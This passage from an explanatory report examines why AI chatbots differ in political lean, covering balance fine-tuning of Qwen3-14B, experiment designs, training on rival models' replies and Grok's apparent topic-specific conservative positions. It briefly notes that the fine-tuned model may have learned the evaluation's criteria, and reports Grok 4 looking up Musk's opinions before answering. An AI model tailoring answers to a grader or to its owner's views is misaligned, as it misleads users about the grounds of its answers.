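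### Training one model for balance

The clearest evidence that training can produce differences of this size comes from changing a single model. Phan and colleagues' extra training of Qwen3-14B, described earlier, raised its score for even tone from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1. After training on about a thousand prompts, this small model outscored every leading model in the comparison. The highest scores among those models were 47.4 for even tone and 87.6 for helpfulness. Differences in pretraining text cannot explain the gains, because the same pretrained model was tested before and after the extra training.

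Some of the gain may have come from the model learning the evaluation's criteria, since the rewards used the same list of rhetorical faults. Phan and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models as judges for training and testing. Although the helpfulness score is called a consistency score, it is an average over single replies, so it would also rise if a model became more useful to only one side. The experiment shows that a modest amount of balance training is enough to change how a model handles political requests, but not that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ because they did different amounts of it.

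A stricter experiment would also control for the effect of seeing more political text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this by training three models on the same political replies, written from four editorial perspectives ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The first model's replies have labels describing their perspective, the second's have no labels, and the third's have shuffled labels. If only the first model becomes more even-handed when asked for an "unbiased" reply, the change must come from the labels rather than the additional text.

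### What else differs between developers

Some developers may train their models on the replies of rival chatbots, which The Decoder suggests is one reason Grok still often answers like the others. This would make models' answers more alike than the guidance their developers give them. A model meant to be conservative could pick up a left lean, or one whose developer has no neutrality policy could learn to present both sides. If this happens, agreement between models is weak evidence that each learned its lean separately from the web.

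Filtering of the training data could instead make models differ, even before anyone trains them to be neutral. Two companies could start from the same web pages and keep different parts of them. The datasets known to resemble one another are public, but OpenAI, Google and xAI keep theirs secret, so it isn't known whether theirs are also similar.

A developer can also change a model's answers on particular topics. Grok is the most likely example, because studies using different methods have found it taking conservative positions. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights in the Post's test, and in PARETO conservatives preferred its replies on deportation and transgender athletes. In Swedish writing tasks, it differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22,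 while the others averaged −0.03.

The Decoder infers that someone intervened on certain topics, since Grok's position on transgender rights matches Elon Musk's. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, also connects Grok's answers to Musk's stated wishes. An intervention is plausible, though not through the public system prompt on X, because these studies used developer interfaces. But a different selection of training text could produce the same pattern. Topic-by-topic results can't fully settle the cause either, since *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on one political topic affects some parts of a model that respond to politics in general, as well as parts that respond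 only to that topic. An edit meant for one issue may therefore change answers on others.

In the summer of 2025, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI then rewrote the system prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A survey in the days before that change would have recorded positions the model had just found online, not positions that came from its training text or a trained rule.
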